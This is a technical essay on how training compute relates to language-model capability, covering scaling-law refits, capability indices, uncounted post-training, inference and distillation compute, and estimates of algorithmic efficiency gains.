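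The factor of 4.3 is a rough estimate. Llama3-8B was trained on 30 times more text than any model used to fit the formula, so its predicted loss is an extrapolation. The formula also assumes that models share the same training text and tokenizer, but Meta and Alibaba used different ones.

### Why developers train small models for so long

According to the refit, the lowest loss for Llama3-8B's compute would come from a model of about 81 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta used about a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text. This raises the predicted loss from 1.968 to 2.022, but the smaller model takes much less compute to run.

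Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token. To match Llama3-8B's predicted loss with as little training compute as possible, a developer would train a 34-billion-parameter model on 0.64 trillion tokens. This would save 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs in training, but the larger model would need 68 billion FLOPs to process each token instead of 16 billion. After about 11 trillion tokens, the extra compute used to run it would equal the training compute saved. A developer who expects to process more tokens than that would use less compute overall by training the smaller model for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that smaller models can run on smaller hardware.

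### Benchmark scores within a family

Loss is convenient for research because it falls steadily as compute grows. Task scores are less predictable, so *ScAn-Bench* left them out of its comparison of scaling methods. Task scores are also hard to study with scaling experiments because few researchers can afford to train a series of large models.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 existing pre-trained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. They then applied principal component analysis, which combines many scores into a few weighted sums, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

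The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. All the tests contribute to the first component, so Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

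S is the capability score, θ is the family's slope, and ν sets its starting level. The line explained more than 90% of the variation within a family (R² > 0.9). Most families have only three to five sizes, and a line can easily fit so few points, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In a stronger test, the researchers used the capability scores to predict results they had held back. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out many-step tasks as an agent.

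Model families differ in both θ and ν, so models from different families can differ in capability even when trained with the same compute. For example, one developer may have better training data or may train mainly on code.

### What happens when a regression pools families

Differences between model families can bias a regression that treats all models as one group. Suppose family A has three models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 floating-point operations, and they score 1, 2 and 3 on capability. Family B has three models at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. Its scores also rise by one point with each tenfold increase in compute, but its models may be better or worse than A's at the same compute.

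| Family B's advantage at equal compute | Slope within each family | Slope of the pooled line | R² of the pooled line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| −1 point | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.89 |

The pooled line is too steep when the family with more compute also has better methods, and too flat when its methods are worse. A high R² doesn't rule this out, as the first row shows. The line is likely to be too steep in data that cover several years, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

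Giving each family its own constant in the regression avoids this bias, because the slope then comes only from comparing models within families. This requires at least two models per family, which rules it out for most of the commercial models in the persuasion study. Among the chat-tuned models, the Qwen and Llama slopes were both steeper than the pooled slope, as in the last row of the table.

Giving each model family its own constant doesn't account for differences in slope between families. If the slopes differ, a single fitted slope is an average that depends mostly on the families with the widest range of compute.

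### Compute and scores across hundreds of models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference in performance between models from many developers compute explains. They used the 6ND rule to calculate the compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its compute, release period and developer. They corrected the scores for random guessing and converted them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.

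A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or 20% to 35%. The scatter around this trend was large:

- Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those of ten major developers.
- All the factors together explained 53% and 64%.
- Even after adjusting for developer and release period, the models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from their compute as those at the 10th would from 41 times as much.

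A factor of 41 is 1.6 orders of magnitude, about half the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of compute in the data. Post-training probably causes some of this scatter. Most of the data came from a leaderboard where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, with different scores despite identical pre-training compute.

The slope was also flatter for large models. Among the major developers' models, it was 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. A study that includes only large models may therefore find a weaker relation than one that also includes small models.

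Mertens and colleagues argue that compute explains most of the progress of the best models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. In their regression, compute accounts for a rise of 2.9, partly offset by a loss of efficiency. But they assume that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOPs, or about 4 × 10^27, which is 19 times the figure in the persuasion study. With that study's figure and the same slope, compute would account for a rise of about 1.9, or three quarters of the total. The claim that compute explains the whole gain therefore depends on a doubtful estimate. Compute would still be the largest factor, and they also found it dominant when they excluded the least certain compute estimates.

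Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the best result developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. Using thousands of post-trained models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. For a base model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOPs, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

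This upper limit followed compute more closely than the scores of pre-trained models did. From one level of compute to the next, the pre-trained models' scores fell in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the upper limit fell in 5% or 6%. Part of this difference arises because a limit estimated from many models is less noisy than any one model's score. But the result also fits the plausible view that pre-training compute determines how good a model can become, and post-training determines how much of that potential the developer realises.

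For most benchmarks, the limit changed little between model generations. Mathematics was the exception, because newer models kept exceeding older ones' limit. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) similarly found that on two benchmarks, newer models outperformed older ones with equal compute.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) comb
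ines 38 benchmarks into one scale that covers 179 models. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Every model has one capability value, and every benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, models with capabilities of 1.5 and 2.5 would score 18% and 82%.

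Software searches for the values that best reproduce all 1,324 known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as other models' scores connect those tests. For example, if many models have been run on both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much the tests differ in difficulty, so a model run on only one of them can be placed on the common scale.

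The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method estimates capability without using compute, so researchers can test how the two are related. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. They had enough data to estimate the slope within three model families.

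| Family | Capability gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute increase equivalent to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.41 | about 340 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | about 190 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | about 6,300 times |

The last column is calculated from the fitted slopes and assumes the developer changes only compute. The three families come from the same company, but their values differ by a factor of more than 30. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low value for LLaMA 3.1 and trust it less than the others.

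Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, a metric developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope relating time horizon to compute had an R² of 0.906, after allowing for differences in level between them. The researchers measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the others from benchmark scores.

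They then replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss according to the Chinchilla formula, as in the example of Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, and R² rose to 0.949. For the persuasion study's ten chat-tuned models, the correction with the refitted constants raises R² only from 0.91 to 0.92. The correction is easy to apply when parameters and tokens are public, but it doesn't account for better data or post-training.

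### Usefulness at work

Better benchmark scores don't guarantee that people get more done. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) measured productivity directly by having 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with no model. Each tenfold increase in the model's compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

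Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. A tenfold increase in compute reduced task time by 6.3%, or about a minute and a half on a 25-minute task. If the effect continued at the same rate, a thousandfold increase would save about 18%. Having any model at all made a much larger difference, raising participants' basic earnings per minute by 81%.

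In the second experiment, the models' own answers got better with compute, but the work people produced with them stayed at about the same standard. Merali suggests that people stop once the result is good enough. Translators may have behaved differently because a better machine translation needs little further work, though neither experiment tested this. Participants in the second experiment used a simple chat interface with few tools, so the results may understate how much larger models help with tasks that need other software.

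### Should an index replace compute?

A capability index has clear advantages for comparing commercial models because it requires only test scores, which are easier to get than compute figures, and reflects the quality of the data and post-training. The June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97 on Ho and colleagues' scale. At their average slope, this gain corresponds to using about 2.6 times as much compute, but a count of pre-training FLOPs would not include any part of the gain that came from post-training.

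The ECI also predicts METR's time horizon well. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Repeating this test now would be partly circular, because Epoch AI now includes the time horizons in the ECI.

An index doesn't isolate the effect of compute, however. If models with higher scores are more persuasive, the cause could be scale, data or post-training. To predict how ten times more compute would affect persuasiveness, a researcher would also need to know how much compute raises the index, and the three LLaMA slopes show how uncertain that is. Putting compute and the index in the same regression doesn't solve the problem, because if compute makes models more persuasive by making them more capable, controlling for the index will hide compute's effect.

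Another weakness is that equal gains on the ECI needn't mean equal increases in ability, whereas a FLOP is the same unit everywhere on the compute scale. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a gain of 15 points may mean a different increase in ability at different points on the scale. The size of a step on the index depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, so a straight-line trend in the index is partly a product of that assumption.

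The choice of tests matters too, because one number can't describe every ability. Studies agree on a broad first component of test scores but differ on the second. For Ruan and colleagues, the second was mathematics and programming. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which it was strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Claude models. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), which uses 29 benchmarks, the second component separates skill at carrying out tasks as an agent from knowledge and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that only the first component rose clearly with compute. If persuasion depends partly on skills outside that component, neither compute nor a general index will measure those skills.

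For open models with known training data and identical post-training, compute is the better measure of scale, ideally with the Chinchilla correction and a separate constant for each family. An index would be more useful for predicting how persuasive a new commercial model will be. Researchers studying both groups could report results against each measure, but they would first have to test many of the small models themselves, because Epoch AI focuses on frontier models and has fewer scores for small ones.

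## Which compute does the figure leave out?

A pre-training figure leaves out the compute used for post-training, for answering with the finished model, for any other models that helped train it, and for experiments before the final run. These omissions used to make little difference to how OpenAI's main models ranked, because each GPT model had more training compute than the one before and was better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not follow this pattern.

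### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOPs of pre-training compute to continue the trend.

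GPT-5 is still the more capable model. On the ECI, which fixes GPT-5 at 150, Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137.2, with an interval of 131.4 to 139.3. That 12.8-point gap is slightly larger than the 11.4-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 may have had ten times GPT-4's compute. But GPT-5's score is for its "high" reasoning setting, so some of its lead comes from extra inference compute.

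Epoch AI attributes the drop in training compute to a change in post-training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

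An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance at about a ninth of the total cost. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between tests. It also includes the benefit of o1's longer answers.

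This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though it isn't clear how much that mattered.

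These motives are an outsider's inference and are less certain than the claim that GPT-5 used less compute. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. It predicted that GPT-6, then unreleased, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large a share of the compute budget to grow without adding much to the total.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

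Ordinary fine-tuning takes so little compute that leaving it out is harmless. The persuasion study's chat-tuning used 100,000 conversations. If each had 1,000 tokens and the researchers trained on them once, that is 100 million tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to pre-train the Llama models. The 6ND rule applies to both stages, so fine-tuning would add less than 0.001 per cent to a Llama model's total.

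Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. The model first writes answers to a set of problems, which takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes another six. Epoch AI estimated the compute for three reasoning models whose developers had published enough details.

| Model | Developer | Reinforcement learning (FLOPs) | Compared with pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
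| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | About 10^23 | Less than 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | About 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |

The DeepSeek-R1 estimate assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The estimate is consistent with the compute needed to generate the answers and train on them, since 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion is 5.9 × 10^23 floating-point operations.

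Some of the best-known models are missing from the table. For o1 and related models, Epoch AI could only assume that reasoning training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. OpenAI showed a graph in which o3, released four months after o1, had ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks the graph almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone, but OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the axis.

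If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every four months, a stage that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected reasoning training to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training budgets, which were rising about fourfold a year.

The next table shows how far a model would move along the persuasion study's horizontal axis if the pre-training figure also included reinforcement learning compute.

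| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Shift in orders of magnitude | Equivalent at the pooled slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.01 pp |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.13 pp |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.48 pp |
| 1,000% | 1.04 | 1.66 pp |

Even at DeepSeek-R1's 20%, the shift is tiny compared with the 3.15 percentage point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Adding the missing FLOPs would therefore explain little of a difference like that, unless OpenAI used far more compute to post-train the newer version than was normal at the time.

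### Inference

At two FLOPs per parameter per token, the inference compute for an answer is approximately

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model generates and N, as before, counts only active parameters. The formula leaves out attention, and reading the prompt costs about another 2N per token.

Suppose Llama3-70B writes a 400-token answer, or a little under 300 words. Then suppose it writes twelve drafts of the answer, and a scoring program picks the best one to show the user.

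| | One answer | Best of twelve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens generated | 400 | 4,800 |
| Compute for drafting | 5.6 × 10^13 FLOPs | 6.7 × 10^14 FLOPs |
| Pre-training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs |

Writing twelve drafts with Llama3-70B takes twelve times as much compute as writing one, but the pre-training figure is the same. If the scorer that chooses among them is good, the user gets a better answer. Scoring with a separate 8-billion-parameter model would add about 11% to the drafting compute, while using Llama3-70B itself to read all twelve drafts would double it.

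The eleven extra drafts per answer use so little compute that Llama3-70B would have to answer about 10 billion times before they added up to the compute used in its pre-training. Popular services can reach that number, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, presumably not counting what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million.

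Anyone can calculate the inference compute of an open model from its size and the length of its answers. The number of parameters in a closed model is usually secret, but a researcher can still record the reasoning setting, as Epoch AI does in its list of ECI scores. For example, Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens.

### Teacher models and synthetic data

Many developers use distillation, in which they train a small model (the student) on text written by a larger one (the teacher). The student's pre-training figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and generate the text.

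Generating a token costs two FLOPs per teacher parameter, and training on it costs six per student parameter. If the student sees each token once, the ratio of generating cost to training cost is

N_teacher / (3 × N_student)

A teacher model three times the student's size uses as much compute to generate the training text as the student uses to train on it. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated text, generation uses ten times as much compute as training.

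In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer with a fixed budget should distil reasoning into a small model or train a larger model on plain answers. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can switch its reasoning on and off. It answered the same questions both ways, producing one dataset of plain answers and another with the reasoning written out. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

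Student models trained on reasoning texts usually did better than students of the same size trained on plain answers. At 7 billion parameters, they scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics, compared with 45.0% for the plain-answer students. But the reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took much more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared students by the compute spent on this training, larger students trained on plain answers usually did better.

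| Task | Plain answers | Reasoning | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General multiple choice | 7B student, 79.1% | 3B student, 75.6% | Reasoning used 5 times as much |
| Open-ended mathematics | 7B student, 45.0% | 1.5B student, 43.7% | Reasoning used 1.6 times as much |

Reasoning students were competitive with plain-answer students only on open-ended tasks, and mainly when they had at least 7 billion parameters. The paper is inconsistent about how competitive they were. According to one passage, no reasoning student matched a plain-answer student with equal training compute, but according to a later one, the larger reasoning students reliably did so on open-ended tasks. The researchers also found that a student could get most of the benefit of reasoning by training on plain answers first and using reasoning texts for only the last 25% to 50% of the examples.

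In this experiment, the formula that Boizard and colleagues used for training compute counts only the student's fine-tuning. It omits the compute used by the teacher and in the students' pre-training, and both amounts are large. The teacher has 22 billion active parameters (the "A22B" in its name), so writing each token took about as much compute as training the 7B student on it, and about 15 times as much as training the 0.5B student. This compute is easier to justify when one dataset is used to train several students, as it was here.

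The figure also leaves out the compute used to pre-train the students. If the 7B and 3B students were pre-trained on the same number of tokens, the 7B student started with 2.3 times as much compute. That doesn't matter to someone who downloads both for free, but a developer who had to pre-train them would need to count the extra compute against the larger student. The study didn't test students above 14 billion parameters or reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

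It is harder to decide how much of the teacher's own training to count. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini before the small reinforcement learning stage in the table above, so that stage's 4 × 10^19 FLOPs is a poor guide to how much compute went into the model's reasoning ability. In some cases, the teacher's developer has not agreed to its model being used this way. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

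If a student model took 10^24 FLOPs to train and its teacher model took 10^26, counting the teacher in full makes the student's total 101 times as large. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among ten students makes each total 11 times as large. Neither method accounts for the teacher's other uses, such as answering customers. Epoch AI raised the question of whether to count a teacher but didn't answer it. The EU's rules leave out the teacher's training but count the compute used to generate private data.

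### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run comes after a long series of smaller ones. Developers test ideas at different scales, abandon some runs and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' spending on compute for research and development went to the final runs of released models.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
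| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the end of the year. The shares are less certain than the totals because Denain and Wu had to convert estimated FLOPs into dollars. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without that family of models, its share would be at least 12%.

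Spending isn't proportional to FLOPs, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If OpenAI's experiments had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the FLOPs instead of 9.6%, and most of the compute would still have gone to other work.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop in total, counting experiments. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

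That total depends on how one divides compute shared between models. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at "GPT-5", so some of what OpenAI learned from it presumably went into the eventual GPT-5. Epoch AI similarly says that the research behind GPT-5 probably informs GPT-6. Counting all of a year's experiments toward the model released at the end of it would therefore be arbitrary.

Leaving out experiments matters less when comparing models. If every developer's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final run, including them would move every model one unit to the right and leave the slope unchanged. The slope would change only if the ratio differed between large and small models, and data from three companies aren't enough to show whether it does.

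### Can the stages be added together?

A developer could add up the FLOPs from every stage. That total would be the right figure for electricity use and legal thresholds, which depend on the number of operations regardless of what they achieved. It tracks cost less closely. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning (1% to 10% in their appendix), so an hour of a chip's time would yield fewer FLOPs in reinforcement learning.

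As a predictor of what a model can do, the sum has a more serious problem. Suppose a score depends on pre-training compute P and reinforcement learning compute R as follows:

score = a + b × log10(P) + b × log10(R)

Using the same slope b for P and R follows Epoch AI's remark that tripling one was about as useful as tripling the other. For example, a developer might have a model with P at 10^25 FLOPs and R at 10^23, the old ratio of 100 to 1, and another 9 × 10^23 FLOPs to spend.

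| Where the extra compute goes | Total compute | Gain in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.04 × b |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.00 × b |

The totals are identical, but the gain is 27 times larger if the compute goes to reinforcement learning. This advantage disappears as R approaches P, so a sum would be least misleading for models that split their compute about evenly between the two.

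This equation assumes, probably wrongly, that the benefit of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on how good the pre-trained model is. The two slopes may also differ by task. Epoch AI considers it highly uncertain how well reasoning training carries over from mathematics and coding to subjects where answers are harder to check. Political persuasion is such a subject, so a weighting of the stages based on mathematics tests could be badly wrong for it.

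Inference compute fits into a sum even less well. Adding the compute for one answer changes a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs by less than one part in a billion, even if the model writes twelve drafts. The compute for all the answers a model ever gives would be large, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity, which doesn't make the model better.

It makes more sense to record pre-training compute, post-training compute and inference compute per answer separately. Separate figures would have added little to the persuasion study, though, because its analysis of scale included only 17 models, and even the pre-training figures for the closed models were estimates.

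## Can the figure be corrected for better algorithms?

A researcher can correct a compute figure for better algorithms by multiplying it by the factor by which newer methods reduce the compute needed. Estimates of how fast this factor grows range from about 2 to 60 times a year. They differ partly because the data is limited. The factor also seems to depend on the model's size and on which older method is used for comparison.

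### What the correction measures

If a model took C FLOPs to train and an older reference method would need C_ref FLOPs to reach the same result, the efficiency gain is C_ref / C. Multiplying C by this gain gives the efficiency-adjusted compute, which is therefore C_ref. Developers rarely train a second model with the reference method, so researchers have to estimate C_ref. They also have to choose what counts as the same result, because loss on a fixed text and scores on a benchmark can give different gains for the same pair of methods.

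A saving in time or money isn't a saving in FLOPs either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest tracking the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They say that algorithmic progress cut it 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, takes apart a similar comparison. A small open program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge for $73, when GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. The post splits this 600-fold saving into rough guesses:

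- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 2.5 times from software that uses the chips better
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 8 times from better data

Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or 1.7 times a year. The post's writer admits to having no experience training language models, so the split is only an illustration, but it shows how easily an estimate of compute gains can include savings that came from elsewhere.

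### Estimating the gain from past models

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The researchers started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from parameters (N) and tokens (D), and let both grow in value over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the 6ND rule gives the efficiency-adjusted compute, which grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if better methods doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12 months, efficiency-adjusted compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

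The researchers collected more than 400 language models with published or newly measured losses on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the details needed for the analysis. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the losses of held-out models well (R² of about 0.91). When a newer model had a lower loss than its parameters and tokens could explain, they attributed the difference to better methods.

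Two versions of the paper give similar central estimates but very different ranges.

| Version | Time for required compute to halve | Interval | Equivalent gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| NeurIPS version | about 8 months | 2 to 22 months (90%) | 2.8 times (1.5 to 64) |

According to Epoch AI, the conference version's interval is wider because the researchers recalculated it with updated data. The shorthand "three times a year" omits this uncertainty.

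The estimate also depends on separating better methods from greater scale, although both came over the same period. The preprint's trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, but the researchers never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models. Their fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how that assumption could distort the result. For the data term of the formula alone, the rate of progress is β_year / β, where β measures how much more data lowers the loss and β_year measures how much the loss falls each year with the same data. Developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, large datasets will tend to be paired with poor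 methods. Data will then look less useful than it is, so the fitted β will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. If developers with better methods use more data, the fitted β will be too high and the estimated rate too low.

Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* found about 0.04. Whitfill's first guess is that the paper's rate of algorithmic progress could be nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to about six years. But the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the original researchers attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, estimates of a true rate of 45% a year ranged from 16.5% to 93%, depending on whether the correlation between data and quality was 0.5 or −0.5. The direction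 of the error is therefore unknown, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't remove the error.

### Later estimates are higher

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale, which combines many benchmarks, instead of loss. Within the Llama families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They then found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.297 units a year beyond the rise expected from their extra compute. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

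Estimates of the gain from better methods range from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because the slope of capability against compute is so uncertain. The first two Llama families give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20 because its capability rose less with compute, so better methods must account for more of the progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. Aaron Scher made the estimate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and set thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he picked the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to show how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. A mean that gives more weight to the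 thresholds he trusted most was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok-3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less compute about a week later, too soon for methods to have improved that much. One reader argued that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the overall result, but withdrew the point after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a mean of 44-fold. The reader also objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that reasoning models use more inference compute to get their scores, and these objections are harder to answer. Scher's best guess, after weighing other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

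Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates and settled on algorithmic improvement of about 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, for all training including post-training. The review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and its author expects the guess to change.

### Frontier progress and cheaper copies

Scher's estimate is so high partly because he measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give to the most advanced models. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because someone has already trained the earlier model, and C_ref is the compute they used. At the frontier, C_ref is the compute needed to train an enormous model with old methods, which nobody has done.

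Catch-up can be faster because the earlier model helps train the later one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But a developer with only BERT's compute couldn't have used distillation to match a model trained with 30 times as much, because no better model existed to learn from.

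Scher compared two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, which implies at least a 40-fold gain per year. The later model's scores came from a reasoning mode that produces much longer answers, so inference compute replaced some of the training compute.

The right rate therefore depends on the question. The catch-up rate is suitable for estimating how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model. It would probably overestimate how capable the largest model will be in two years, so that forecast requires the frontier rate.

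### Does a single multiplier exist?

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Older work on image recognition gives a reason to doubt this. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved in less than one month. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute but may need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one.

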